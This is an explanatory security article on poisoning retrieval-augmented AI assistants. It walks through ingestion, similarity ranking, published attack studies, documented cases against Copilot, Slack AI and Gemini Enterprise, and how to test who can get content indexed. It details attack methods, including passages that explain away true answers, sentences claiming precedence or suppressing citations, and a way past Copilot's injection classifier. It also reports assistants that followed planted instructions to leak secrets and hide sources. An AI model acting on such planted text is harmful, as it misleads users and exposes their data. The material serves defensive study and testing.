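# Knowledge base poisoning through document ingestion: who can get content indexed, and whether its provenance survives

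## How a document becomes evidence for an AI answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages from a knowledge base when a user asks a question, and a language model answers from them. Companies use RAG to give an assistant access to material the model never saw in training, such as wiki pages, support tickets and internal policies. The knowledge base is all the content the system can retrieve from, which for an AI agent can include notes it saved in earlier sessions. Anyone who can add text to the knowledge base can influence the answers other people get. Security researchers call it poisoning when someone places content there so that it misleads or steers later answers or actions.

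### From a saved page to an answer

Suppose an employee edits the company wiki's page on travel expenses, which tells staff to submit claims within 30 days. A week later, a colleague asks the company's AI assistant how long she has to file a claim. *Confundo* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides the process between the edit and the answer into an ingestion phase, which turns the document into searchable pieces, and a serving phase, which starts when the question arrives.

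Ingestion begins with a connector, a program that logs in to the wiki and copies new or changed pages. Text extraction then removes menus and formatting and keeps the words, which can include some that a human reader doesn't see. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (Rai, 2026) cites a web-scale measurement in which roughly 70% of planted instructions were in parts of a page that browsers do not display, such as comments and metadata. An extractor that keeps those parts passes the instructions to the next step.

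Next the software cuts the text into chunks, pieces it stores and retrieves as single units. The simplest method caps the number of words or tokens (the word fragments that models process) in each chunk, and operators commonly choose the cap by trying several on a small set of test questions. An embedding model then converts each chunk into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers, so that texts on similar subjects get vectors pointing in similar directions.

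The pipeline stores the vectors and their texts in the index, the structure that the system searches. It usually stores metadata with them, including the page's address and perhaps its author and the date of the last edit. These fields are the basis for provenance, the record of where a piece of content came from, who wrote it, how it arrived and what happened to it on the way. Similarity search works without them. If the operator later changes the chunk size or the embedding model, the pipeline has to rebuild the index, or re-index.

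When the colleague asks her question, the system converts it into a vector and retrieves the k chunks in the index whose vectors are most similar to it. This is called top-k retrieval, and k is 5 in most of the experiments below. Some systems match keywords instead, or combine the two methods. The software then pastes the chunks and the question into a prompt, and the model writes the answer. *RAG Security and Privacy* (Arzanipour, Behnia and colleagues, 2025) divides the process from question to answer into eight steps and writes the result as y = G(q, D_q), where q is the question, D_q the retrieved documents and G the model.

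The prompt template that Hu and colleagues give is a numbered list of retrieved entries followed by the question, with no line for each entry's author. With a template like that, a sentence an intern pasted in yesterday reaches the model in the same form as one from the finance director.

### How a planted chunk outranks a genuine one

A common measure of similarity between two vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. It is calculated by multiplying the vectors number by number, adding up the products, and dividing the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. A result of 1 means the vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles, which counts as no similarity.

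In a toy version, each vector has three numbers instead of hundreds, representing expense claims, deadlines and other matters. The question about the filing deadline gets the vector (3, 4, 0), which has length 5. The genuine chunk also covers receipts and mileage rates, so its vector points partly away from the question's. Someone has planted a second chunk, written for this one question, that gives the deadline as 90 days.

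| Chunk | Vector | Sum of products | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted: claims within 90 days | (3, 4, 1) | 25 | 25 / (5 × 5.10) = 0.98 |
| Genuine: claims within 30 days, receipts, mileage | (3, 3, 3) | 21 | 21 / (5 × 5.20) = 0.81 |
| Parental leave policy | (1, 2, 4) | 11 | 11 / (5 × 4.58) = 0.48 |

The model receives only the false deadline when k = 1, and when k = 2 it receives both deadlines and has to choose between them. The arithmetic doesn't measure truth or authority. Honest pages tend to cover several things, so a page written to match one question can outrank them on that question.

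### False statements and hidden instructions

The planted chunk in the example contains a false claim. Planted text can also contain instructions telling the model to do something, such as abandon its task or send data somewhere, which researchers call indirect prompt injection. Both kinds of text go through the same pipeline, but a tool that catches nearly all of the instructions can miss nearly all of the false claims.

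Rai measured this directly. He trained a small language model to sit between the search step and the answering model, read the question together with the retrieved text, and flag hidden instructions. On his own test set it caught 99.4% of malicious texts, with false alarms on 2.6% of benign ones. He then gave it 300 fluent, factually false passages from PoisonedRAG, an attack described below, and it flagged two of them. A keyword filter that had caught 68.8% of the attacks in the first test caught none. The same small model had flagged 14.3% of the false passages before its training, so learning to spot instructions made it worse at spotting lies. (The 99.4% is itself probably flattering, since one generator produced both the training and the test data.)

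Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) found a similar gradient in *Trustworthy RAG*, using a detector that combines pattern matching, consistency checks between documents and outlier detection. It caught every document with an appended override instruction, 53% of those with an appended contradiction, 20% of those with subtly false qualifiers, and none in which the attacker had swapped a name or a number. Each run had only about 15 poisoned samples, so the 0% is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 20%. The team also counted a miss when the search had not retrieved the poisoned document, so the figures somewhat understate the detector's performance. They report that the ranking held across repeated runs.

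A filter can learn to recognise an injected instruction by its imperative verbs, its claims about roles or permissions, or a demand that doesn't fit what the user asked. A false sentence such as "Submit claims within 90 days" has the same form as the true one and differs only in the number. To reject it, a checker needs either an independent source for the fact or a record of who wrote the sentence. Public facts often have an independent source, sometimes in the model's own training data, but a company's deadline for expense claims may be written down in only one place. Provenance is then almost the only way to check it.

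### The two conditions of PoisonedRAG

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2025, describes the attack that established the framework for this research. The attacker picks a set of target questions and a false answer for each, then adds N texts per question to the knowledge base to maximise the share of target questions for which the system gives the chosen answer. That share is the attack success rate, and it always depends on a scoring rule. *PoisonedRAG* counts a success when the chosen answer appears as a string anywhere in the response.

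A planted text must rank among the top k results for the target question (the retrieval condition) and make the model produce the chosen answer when it has that text as context (the generation condition). These conditions can conflict because the text most similar to a question is the question itself, which doesn't contain the answer. The attack therefore splits each planted text into two parts. For generation, a language model writes a short passage that supports the false answer, and retries until a test model, given only that passage, produces the answer. This took fewer than three attempts on average. For retrieval, an attacker who cannot inspect the search component puts the target question in front of the passage. This did about as well as mathematically optimised wording.

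With five planted texts per question and Google's PaLM 2 as the model, the crude version succeeded on 97% of questions over Natural Questions (a corpus of 2.7 million texts), 99% over HotpotQA (5.2 million) and 91% over MS-MARCO (8.8 million). The usual summary, "about 90% with five texts", leaves out that the system also retrieved only five texts per question. On Natural Questions, 96% of the retrieved texts were planted, so the prompt contained almost no genuine evidence. When Zou and colleagues retrieved more than five texts, genuine texts came back into the prompt and the success rate fell.

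The paper's comparisons also test the two conditions separately. Planting the bare question got the text retrieved every time but produced the chosen answer in 2% to 6% of cases. An optimised string of the kind used to jailbreak models was never retrieved on any corpus and succeeded 1% to 2% of the time. The false passage alone, without the part meant to get it retrieved, still produced the chosen answer in 69%, 100% and 57% of cases on the three corpora. A passage about the right subject is often retrieved without special effort, so the search step can't be relied on to filter out unskilled attackers.

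These numbers come from tests on older models, such as PaLM 2, GPT-4 and LLaMA-2. Hu and colleagues point out that benchmark documents are often so short that chunking never cuts them. In a working pipeline, a chunk boundary can split the planted text, leaving fragments that match the question less well and are less persuasive. They found that earlier attacks lost much of their effect when this happened, and that even a slight rephrasing of the question could halve it. In Zou and colleagues' own test, rephrasing reduced PoisonedRAG's success rate less, from 97% to 87% on Natural Questions. Hu's team then trained a text generator to withstand chunking and rephrasing, and its texts were up to 1.68 times as effective as the older ones at planting false facts. If the 2024 attack has little effect on a chunked index, that is therefore only weak evidence that the index resists poisoning.

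### Attacks with a single document

*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) reduced the number of planted texts per question from five coordinated texts to one with an attack named CorruptRAG, which presents the true answer as outdated. In *One Shot Dominance*, Chang, Li and colleagues describe AuthChain, an attack that also needs only one document and backs the false answer with a chain of invented evidence and authority. Two papers from 2026 build on both.

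In *ToxicRAG*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote the planted document as a news update. They acknowledged the accepted answer, invented events that overturned it, and attributed the new answer to several authorities. They tested 100 questions from each of the same three datasets on four small open models (Llama 3, Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, with 4 to 8 billion parameters). Success rates were 86–91% on Natural Questions, 74–80% on HotpotQA and 61–63% on MS-MARCO.

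I would not carry those rates over to a company wiki, and the corpora are the main reason.

The team indexed only the passages tied to the sampled questions, which came to 115 to 127 for Natural Questions, 200 for HotpotQA and 9,139 for MS-MARCO, and then added 100 planted documents to each index. Planted documents made up nearly half of the Natural Questions index but only about 1% of the MS-MARCO index. On MS-MARCO, a planted document reached the top five for only 66% of questions, and the attack's success rate was lowest. The rates also come from single runs. Another run in the paper, with nominally the same model, search component and k, gives 71% on Natural Questions, compared with 88% in the main table.

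*DenialRAG* (Zhurekbay, Liu and Li, 2026) uses a passage of at most 100 words, short enough to fit inside an ordinary chunk. The passage names the correct answer and explains it away as a common mistake. The paper tests this attack and four earlier ones against eight models on the same three datasets, using one document per question for each attack. The table gives success rates in per cent for five of the models, in the order Natural Questions / HotpotQA / MS-MARCO. "Direct injection" is a blunt, instruction-style text.

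| Model | PoisonedRAG, one text | Direct injection | CorruptRAG | DenialRAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 68 / 73 / 61 | 50 / 57 / 41 | 77 / 85 / 70 | 89 / 94 / 86 |
| GPT-4o | 33 / 44 / 25 | 41 / 59 / 36 | 44 / 57 / 36 | 55 / 61 / 41 |
| GPT-5.2 | 55 / 66 / 40 | 92 / 99 / 91 | 82 / 91 / 80 | 69 / 77 / 62 |
| GPT-5.5 | 46 / 46 / 30 | 54 / 57 / 53 | 76 / 91 / 69 | 44 / 44 / 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4-flash | 49 / 46 / 35 | 34 / 35 / 43 | 60 / 49 / 46 | 60 / 49 / 48 |

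Stronger models resist better on average: DenialRAG's mean success rate falls from 83.5% on the four cheaper models to 53.2% on the four frontier ones. But the drop depends heavily on how the lie is framed. CorruptRAG's rate falls by only about 12 points and still reaches 91% on HotpotQA with GPT-5.5. Zhurekbay and colleagues suggest that a strong model can check a flat denial of a known fact against its own knowledge, but not a claim that the fact has since changed. They did not test that explanation directly. If it is right, the falling rates should not reassure a company much, because its internal deadlines and prices change often and the model never learned them.

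Adding genuine evidence did not reliably help either. In a separate test, the team always included the planted passage in the prompt, along with up to 19 genuine ones. DenialRAG's success rate stayed between 87% and 93% on Mistral-7B and between 83% and 90% on Llama 3.1. Defences applied at answer time had mixed results. Having the model weigh the passages against its own knowledge cut DenialRAG's success rate from 69% to 8% on GPT-5.2 over Natural Questions, but only from 89% to 77% on Mistral-7B.

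The scoring rule is again string matching, which may overstate success here because it counts responses that mention the false answer only to dismiss it. Zou and colleagues checked the rule by hand for their own attack and found modest differences (97% by string matching against 92% by human judgement with GPT-4), but a passage that presents both answers probably makes a model more likely to mention both. Lu and colleagues used a language model as judge, so their rates are not directly comparable with those in the table.

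### The assumption behind the rates

All of these experiments start with the poison already in the corpus. Zou and colleagues assume that the attacker can inject N texts per question, and support this with examples such as malicious Wikipedia edits and company insiders. Zhurekbay and colleagues allow the attacker exactly one insertion. Lu and colleagues state that their evaluation does not cover whether a particular deployment gives an attacker such write access. The formal definition from Arzanipour and colleagues also starts after the injection, and it counts an attack as successful once a planted document is retrieved, whatever the model answers.

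That is a reasonable way to study models and search components, but it leaves open whether an unprivileged user, meaning someone with no administrative or curating rights over the knowledge base, could have put the text there. On the company wiki, the answer depends on who can edit the expenses page, which parts of the wiki the connector copies, and whether anything checks a saved page before it is indexed. The success rates above don't measure this access, and even an attack that works 97% of the time fails if the attacker can't get text into the index.

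## Who can write to the sources that are indexed

An attacker first has to find a location that the system reads and that the attacker can write to. MITRE's *RAG Poisoning*, an entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, treats finding the indexed locations as a separate technique. An operator has better information for listing these locations, because the connectors' settings show which locations the connectors read.

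### An inventory for one company

The company with the travel-expenses page, here called Brackwater Pumps, has 300 employees and runs two assistants, one for staff and one for customers on its website. The table lists every route by which text written by employees or outsiders can reach either assistant. All the entries are invented, though several follow the documented cases below.

| Route | Least privileged writer | Review before indexing | Delay before indexing | Whose answers it can reach |
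|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploads to the staff assistant | Any employee | None | 5 minutes | All staff |
| Wiki | Any employee, including interns and contractors | None; page owners get an email after the edit | Up to 1 hour | All staff |
| Shared drives | Any employee, and outside partners with access to a folder | None | 10 minutes | Everyone with access to the file |
| Chat | Any employee, in any public channel | None | 5 minutes | All staff |
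| Email | Anyone who knows an employee's address | Spam and malware filter | 5 minutes | The recipient, or everyone on a mailing list |
| Calendar invitations | Anyone who knows an employee's address | Spam filter; the entry appears before the invitee accepts it | 5 minutes | The invitee |
| Support tickets | Any customer with a free account | A support agent marks the ticket as solved | Overnight | Support staff and customers |
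| Web forms | Anyone, without an account | Automated check for bots | Overnight | Sales staff |
| Code repositories | Issues: anyone with a free account. Code: any developer | Issues: none. Code: one other developer | 1 hour | Engineers |
| Crawled pages | Anyone who can comment on one of 40 industry websites | Each site's own moderators, if it has any | Up to 1 week | All staff and customers |
| Third-party feeds | A clerk at a parts supplier | Automated format check | Overnight | All staff and customers |
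| Live web search | Anyone who can post on a page that the search engine returns | The site's moderators, if any | None at Brackwater: the assistant fetches the page when someone asks | Any employee who asks |

The second column should come from the permission settings. At Brackwater, the correct entry for the expenses page is "any employee", because the wiki lets every account edit it by default. Most people would name the human resources team, because it writes the policy pages.

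Automatic copying can make it even easier to get content indexed. Suppose a script posts each new web-form message to a public chat channel so that the sales team sees it quickly. The chat connector indexes that channel, so an anonymous stranger can now reach all staff within five minutes, instead of only the sales team overnight. If a process copies text from source A to source B without review, everyone who can write to A can also write to B. A helpdesk tool that saves customers' attachments to a shared drive creates the same kind of path, as does an AI agent that saves notes to its memory after reading an email. Whoever fills in the table has to trace these copies backwards until no more turn up.

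A record of a review needs to include what the review checks. A spam filter looks for bulk mail and malware, so it can't tell whether a deadline should be 30 or 90 days. A support agent who marks a ticket as solved confirms that the customer's problem has gone away, but not necessarily that everything the customer wrote in the ticket is correct.

The delay between an edit and its indexing is the time anyone has to notice a bad edit before it can affect an answer. Administrators can read the indexing schedule in the connector's settings or measure the delay with a canary document, a harmless file that contains a unique marker. They should also record how long text stays searchable after someone deletes the original, because some pipelines add new text quickly but remove old text slowly or never.

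### The connector's borrowed authority

Only two administrators at Brackwater can write to the index directly, but an intern can change its contents by editing the expenses page, which he has permission to do. The wiki connector logs in with its own account, which has permission to read every page and copy the edit into the index. The intern can therefore influence the answers that 300 people receive without anyone exceeding their permissions.

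*ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) describes this kind of problem as a confused deputy, a term from a 1988 paper by Norm Hardy. A confused deputy is a program that someone with fewer rights tricks into using its rights on their behalf. Here the deputy is the retrieval system, which takes the intern's text and shows it to people who would never have opened the page, as part of an answer they are inclined to trust.

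The intern can also exploit the access rights of whoever asks a question, because an assistant usually searches with those rights. If Brackwater's finance director asks about expenses, the search may return the intern's page along with payroll files that only she can open, and both go into the same prompt. A false deadline on the intern's page does harm without involving the payroll files. A hidden instruction can do more, because a model that follows it is acting on material the intern has no right to see.

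RoyChowdhury and colleagues trace this to the prompt, which does not reliably separate what the model should obey from what it should only read. They considered having the model ignore all instructions in retrieved text, but saw that this would interfere with some legitimate requests. For example, an employee may ask for a sales summary that follows the company's guide to writing them, which requires the model to follow instructions in a retrieved document.

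### What read permissions protect

Brackwater's assistant checks permissions before it passes a chunk to the model, so an intern who asks about salaries gets nothing from the payroll folder. This protects confidentiality by confirming that the person asking may see the text, but it doesn't check whether the text is true or whether its writer was an appropriate source on the subject.

In the ConfusedPilot scenario, the attacker shares the false file with the victim so that the victim is allowed to read it and the access check succeeds. Spark Research Lab blames the attack on improper setup of access control and data security on its project website, *ConfusedPilot*. This is only partly convincing, since the attack also works when every permission is set as the company intended. Creating a file and sharing it with a colleague are ordinary employee rights that most companies would be reluctant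 to remove.

A dispute over Slack's AI assistant in August 2024 shows how the two questions get mixed up. PromptArmor's *Data Exfiltration from Slack AI via Indirect Prompt Injection* demonstrates an attack by someone with only an ordinary account in the victim's workspace. The attacker posted an instruction in a new public channel with no other members. The victim had stored an API key, a secret code that lets one program use another, in a private channel. When the victim asked Slack AI for the key, the search returned both messages. Slack AI followed the attacker's instruction and displayed a link inviting the victim to log in again. Clicking it would have sent the key to the attacker's server.

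The attacker never had access to the private channel, and the victim had never joined the public one. Slack AI's citations were not a reliable way to trace the attack. The answer cited only the victim's private message, but in a second demonstration, which produced a phishing link, Slack AI did cite the planted message.

PromptArmor, a security company, reported the problem to Slack on August 14. On August 19 Slack replied that the evidence was insufficient. It wrote that all members of a workspace can search and view messages in public channels, and that "This is intended behavior." Slack was correct about who may read a message, but PromptArmor's complaint was about what the message could do once the assistant had read it. PromptArmor published its findings, and Slack (2024) announced that it had deployed a patch on August 20. Slack described the circumstances as very limited and specific,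 and said it had no evidence of unauthorised access to customer data.

Slack AI also started drawing on uploaded files and connected drives on August 14, and PromptArmor warned that an outsider's PDF could carry an instruction into a workspace once an employee uploaded it. PromptArmor had finished testing before the change, so it had not tested this route.

Read permissions limit how far poisoned text can spread, since a false file shared with five people can affect only those people's answers. The last column of the inventory therefore depends on these permissions. Limiting who can write is a separate control. Mandy (2024), in *ConfusedPilot*, puts it first on his list of mitigations, advising companies to restrict and scrutinise who can upload, modify or delete the data that a RAG system uses. On Brackwater's wiki, that would mean letting only human resources edit the expenses page, which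 is easy for one page but much harder for a shared drive with thousands of files.

### An employee with one shared file

RoyChowdhury and colleagues tested Copilot for Microsoft 365, the assistant built into Microsoft's office software. Copilot drew on files in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. The attacker in their threat model is an employee who can save a file to the company's drive and share it with colleagues and Copilot, but can't change anyone else's prompt or documents.

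Their example is a saleswoman who wants her company to close its operations in a region where sales are growing. She writes a report falsely showing that sales are falling and shares it with the sales director, who then asks Copilot how sales are going. The attack failed when the file contained only the false figures. Copilot described both her report and the genuine one, named their authors and linked to each, so the director could see that they conflicted.

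The saleswoman then added a sentence stating that her document took precedence over all others, and Copilot presented only her version. She used another sentence to suppress the citation, so the director received a false answer and could not see who had written its source. In another variant she labelled the content confidential, and Copilot refused to answer questions about the subject, even though the genuine report was still available.

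The saleswoman's first false report only contradicted the genuine one, which may be why it failed when single planted texts succeeded in the laboratory. The most successful of those texts explained away the true answer. Her report is also only one worked example, and the paper gives no success rates over repeated trials, so it doesn't establish that false statements without instructions are harmless in Copilot.

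The paper also measures how long the attacks take to work. The team filled SharePoint with documents generated from the HotpotQA dataset, planted malicious ones among them, and repeated the same question until Copilot's answer changed. The fastest single attack was the claim of precedence, which took 74 seconds with one planted file among 100 genuine ones. The slowest was the confidentiality label, which took 712 seconds with 50 planted files among 500. These times probably include more than indexing, because suppressing the citation took 213 seconds with the same 100 genuine files and one planted file. Even in the slowest case, a human reviewer would have had less than twelve minutes to catch a file after someone saved it.

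Copilot went on using the false figures for about 42 seconds after the saleswoman deleted the document, and for about 74 seconds when she kept the document but removed the false text. After the deletion, its answer linked to a file that no longer existed. Dark Reading's *ConfusedPilot Attack Can Manipulate RAG-Based AI Systems* (2024) repeats the warning that corrupted information can persist after someone removes the file. In the published measurements, it persisted for about a minute. The false figures last longer if the director copies Copilot's answer into his own report, because SharePoint then holds them in a document with his name on it.

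The researchers presented the work at the DEF CON security conference in August 2024. Accounts of Microsoft's response differ. In October, Dark Reading credited Microsoft with devising practical mitigations and said the company had not immediately responded to its questions. Mandy, writing for Symmetry Systems, a data security firm whose chief executive supervised the research, credited the researchers with the mitigations and said Microsoft had contacted them. Neither account mentions a patch. Mandy also claims that the attack affects all major RAG implementations. Spark Research Lab reports seeing the problem in systems that use other models, including Llama and Vicuna, but all of the paper's measurements are from Copilot.

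### Outsiders who send a message

Anyone who knows an employee's email address can put text in that employee's mailbox. Only a company's own staff can use Copilot, but it searches their mailboxes, including emails from strangers. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack in which Ravia's team at Aim Labs sent an email to an employee. The employee only had to ask Copilot an ordinary question for the attack to work.

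Like any planted text, the email had to match the employee's question to be retrieved, and the attackers couldn't know what the employee would ask. The team therefore wrote one long email divided into sections, each introduced as a guide to a common staff subject. If the software chunks such an email, each piece has its own chance of matching a question. Ravia didn't know which embedding model Copilot used, or whether it used a vector index at all, but the method still got the email retrieved for questions on various subjects.

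Microsoft had placed a classifier in front of the model to catch injected instructions. The team got past it by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning an AI system. Once Copilot had retrieved the email, the instructions led it to put sensitive information from its context into a web address, which the employee's browser then requested automatically. Researchers call this kind of attack "zero-click" because the victim doesn't have to open the email or follow a link.

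Ravia compares Copilot in this attack to a Unix program that runs with its owner's rights no matter who starts it. The sender has no access to the company's files, but Copilot has the employee's access, and the sender uses the email to direct what Copilot does with that access. He argues that an email from outside the organisation should not be able to refer to data from inside it, and calls the failure an "LLM scope violation". A system can enforce a rule like that only if the provenance of the text is still available when the question is asked, so that text from outside can be identified.

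Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Aim Labs told Microsoft about the flaw in January 2025 and that Microsoft completed its patch in May. The public learned of the flaw on June 11, when Goldman (2025) reported it in *Fortune*. According to Ravia, Microsoft confirmed that no customers were affected. In *EchoLeak*, a later case study, Reddy and Gujral describe the sender as remote and unauthenticated, so the attacker needed no account on any of the company's systems. Ravia says that, as far as his team knew, no administrator setting would have prevented the attack.

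Google's corporate assistant, Gemini Enterprise, had a similar weakness. Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data* reports that the security company Noma Security discovered the flaw in June 2025 and told Google the same day. Noma named it GeminiJack. An attacker could put the instructions in an email, a calendar invitation or a document, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Patches Gemini Enterprise Vulnerability Exposing Corporate Data*. SC Media's *Google addresses ‘GeminiJack’ exploit affecting Gemini Enterprise* adds that a routine search by the target triggered the attack and the flaw also affected Vertex AI Search, Google's platform for building search tools. Google had patched the flaw by December 2025, when *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* (Paganini, 2025) was published.

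An assistant that helps with scheduling has to read the titles and descriptions of meeting invitations. Calendars are still easy to leave out of an inventory of sources, because few people think of an invitation as a document.

### Public posts indexed in advance

Some companies choose to index material that the public writes. Trail of Bits' *Auditing the Ask Astro LLM Q&A app* examines an open-source chatbot that gives technical support to users of Astronomer, a tool for managing data-processing jobs. The chatbot indexes Astronomer's official documentation and blog, as well as GitHub issues, Stack Overflow threads and a registry of user-submitted code. The public can write to the last three.

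The auditors found only one quality check, a rule that skips Stack Overflow answers with a score of zero or lower. Otherwise the system treated community posts as being as authoritative as the official documentation. Trail of Bits, a security firm, doesn't regard indexing public posts as a mistake in itself. Users often want answers from forums, and the auditors argue that any sufficiently useful RAG system will end up indexing some misleading or malicious text.

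The auditors rated their most serious finding, which they call front-running, high in severity. An attacker who knew when ingestion ran could use several fake accounts to post a whole discussion just before it started, then delete the discussion just after it ended. The forum's moderators might never see the thread, but its text would stay in the index because Ask Astro had no process for removing deleted posts from it.

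This limits how much Brackwater can rely on the moderators in its inventory. The company crawls its 40 industry websites once a week. A moderator who removes bad comments within a day protects the website's readers well, but doesn't protect Brackwater if the crawler came an hour after the comment went up. Trail of Bits recommends deleting indexed text promptly when a moderator removes the source. It also recommends having people review the database, since forum moderators have their own aims and don't work for the company that runs the chatbot.

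The auditors attribute the missing deletion check mainly to Ask Astro's purpose as a reference implementation, an example for other developers to learn from. It would be unfair to treat it as a typical finished product. But they also expect many new RAG applications to start from the same design, and developers who copy it will have to add the check themselves. The audit describes no fix for this finding.

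Two bugs in how Ask Astro handled GitHub issues let an attacker fake authorship or hide comments. Ask Astro put each issue into a text template with fields for the title, date and author, followed by the comments, and stored the whole thread as one string. A comment that imitated the template would look to the model like a separate thread, under any author's name the attacker chose. The second bug was in a routine for removing boilerplate, which deleted everything between the first and last pieces it recognised. A commenter could hide all the comments in between by adding another piece at the end.

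The template bug defeats a rule of trusting only statements from the vendor's own staff. The name was part of text the attacker controlled, so anyone who could comment on an issue could invent a statement from a staff member. Trail of Bits rated the GitHub finding low in severity, and the project has fixed it. The audit demonstrates what the code allowed but reports no case of anyone using either weakness against Ask Astro's users.

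### Public pages fetched when someone asks

An assistant with live web search can use text that its operator never indexed. *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov, 2026) studies agents that split a question into many web searches, read the results and write a report with citations. An attacker can easily get write access, since anyone can post a comment on Reddit. It is harder to predict which pages an agent will read, because the agent writes its own search queries.

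Researchers ran 176 questions on 11 topics through three open systems, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink. Between 17% and 23% of the pages each system retrieved came from platforms where users write the content, and more than half of those came from Reddit. In at least 10 of the 11 topics, at least one such page turned up for two or more questions, which makes it easier to predict what the systems will retrieve. In the product-comparison topic, OmniThink retrieved the same YouTube video for 11 different questions. The researchers chose topics where people look for community advice, such as cancelling a subscription or finding a restaurant, so these percentages don't apply to web research in general.

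They then simulated an attack without posting anything online. Their software intercepted the search results and added about 13 words promoting an invented product or business to the excerpt of one frequently retrieved page. The attack can succeed only if the agent retrieves that page, so the overall success rate is the product of two others:

P(mention) = P(page retrieved) × P(mention, given that the page was retrieved)

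| System | Altered page retrieved | Invented name mentioned when the page was retrieved | Invented name mentioned, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 48.6% | 37.1% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 37.8% | 21.7% |

The 38–51% range in the paper's abstract corresponds to the third column. The last column, at 22–37%, is a better guide to how often a user would see the invented name. Altering three pages per topic raised that range to 33–46%.

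A search excerpt is short, so 13 extra words make up a large part of it. The team also tested whole Reddit threads, adding about 130 words at the end of up to three threads per topic. The planted text was at most 4% of what the agents retrieved, but the name still appeared in 18–31% of all runs. The end of a thread is a poor position for an attacker because some systems cut long pages short.

All three systems used GPT-4o-mini, an old, small model, and a current model might be less likely to accept claims about an unknown brand. Zhang and colleagues could not test the attack on commercial agents without publishing false content on the real web, which they considered unethical, but they did compare the agents' citations. Google's Gemini Deep Research took 12.1% of its citations from user-written platforms, and OpenAI's Deep Research took 0.4% (three of 748). If OpenAI's agent rarely reads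 such pages, the attack may rarely work on it, but citations don't show everything an agent has read.

Live retrieval changes two entries in the inventory. When its assistant fetches a page on demand, Brackwater has no indexing delay to measure and no chunk to delete if the page turns out to be false. But much "live" content comes from someone else's index. In Zhang and colleagues' main experiment, the agents read excerpts that the search engine had stored earlier, so they wouldn't see a new comment until the search engine had stored it. The study didn't measure that delay, or how long a planted comment would survive moderation.

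An operator can close this route by blocking the platforms. When the team did this with Co-STORM, the average number of pages per question fell from 12.5 to 10.2, and the average quality score, as judged by another model, fell from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. That measured loss is very small, but the paper still describes blocking as degrading the reports, arguing that the quality measures don't capture the loss of first-hand experience well. This is plausible for restaurant recommendations, but a company that sells pumps would probably lose less by blocking the platforms.

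### Demonstrations and observed abuse

Researchers demonstrated ConfusedPilot, EchoLeak, GeminiJack and the attack on Slack AI on commercial products. The demonstrations show that a person with the stated access could have carried out each attack at the time, but not that anyone did so for gain. Slack had no evidence of unauthorised access, and Ravia says Microsoft confirmed that EchoLeak affected no customers. These are the vendors' own findings, and both attacks could leave the malicious message out of the answer's citations. A company that found a poisoned page in its wiki would also have little reason to announce it. The shortage of public cases is therefore weak evidence about how often employees or outsiders try this on private systems.

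After Zhang and colleagues released a draft of their paper, several online communities told the researchers about being targeted by posts intended to manipulate AI answers. One, a Reddit forum about medical supplements, changed its moderation practices in response. These reports come from moderators, who can see suspicious posts but not whether an assistant ever repeated them.

To estimate the possible harm, the team repeated its simulation with an invented compound and 460 questions about supplements, adapted from posts in similar forums. Co-STORM retrieved the altered page for 99 of the questions, and the compound appeared in 46 of the reports.

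## Testing whether an unprivileged user can get content indexed

Brackwater filled in its inventory from settings pages, which don't always match what the software does. A connector may skip comments even though an administrator ticked the box to include them, or someone may have switched off a review step last year and forgotten about it. To find out what gets indexed, a tester writes harmless text from an intern's or a customer's account, waits for the system to index it, and then asks for it from someone else's account.

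AppSec Labs, a security-testing company, describes the core of this test in its published test cases. The tester finds out who can write to each indexed source, places a document there that matches a common question, and asks the question as a different user. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) is a non-profit that publishes free security guidance. *AI security testing*, from its AI Exchange, adds that the tester should send the document through the real pipeline and confirm that the search step returns it before looking at what the model does with it. Otherwise, if the attack fails, the tester can't tell whether the model resisted the document or the document never reached the index.

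### Permission, accounts and canaries

The tester needs agreement from whoever runs the assistant and from the owner of each source. At Brackwater this immediately rules out testing the crawled pages, which would mean posting made-up statements on other organisations' websites, and the parts feed, which would need the supplier's help. The support agents who review tickets will read them more carefully than usual if they know about the test, so it is better to tell their manager and not them.

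The tester also needs a way to restore the index. AppSec Labs asks for a separate, non-production index that the operator can rebuild afterwards. That is the safest choice, but a small test copy can give misleading results. According to the documentation of *raginject*, an open-source tool for testing RAG systems, almost any text can reach the top three or five results in a corpus of a few dozen documents, but not in one of a few hundred thousand. The test copy may also have different connectors or permissions from the live system. If Brackwater can't copy its whole index and settings, planting harmless canaries in the live index is probably the better test.

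In that case, someone should save a snapshot of the index first, but restore it only in an emergency, because restoring it also discards every genuine edit made since. Before rebuilding the index from its sources, the tester has to delete the canaries from the wiki, or the connector will copy them again.

The writer's account should have the same rights as the person it stands for. Testers' own accounts often have administrative rights, so a canary indexed from one of them doesn't show that an intern could get content indexed. For email and support tickets, the writer uses an outside address or a free customer account. The reader is an ordinary employee who can normally see material from the route being tested and did not help write the canary.

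Each canary states one invented fact about one invented thing, such as "The Tarnbrook valve cover has 47 rivets." Nobody at Brackwater will ask about a Tarnbrook valve cover by chance, so the sentence is unlikely to mislead anyone, but the tester can still retrieve it with a natural question. A random string of letters would be easy to find by searching the index directly but a poor match for any question. The name and the number are in one short sentence so that a chunk boundary is unlikely to separate them. Every canary needs its own invented thing so a hit identifies the exact document and route.

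If a harmless canary gets indexed, a false statement probably would too, but a hidden instruction might not, because a filter could catch it. AppSec Labs' version of the test includes an instruction in the planted document. Testers who need to know about instructions can run a second batch with a harmless instruction, but they should keep its results separate, because those results depend on the filter and the model as well as on the user's access.

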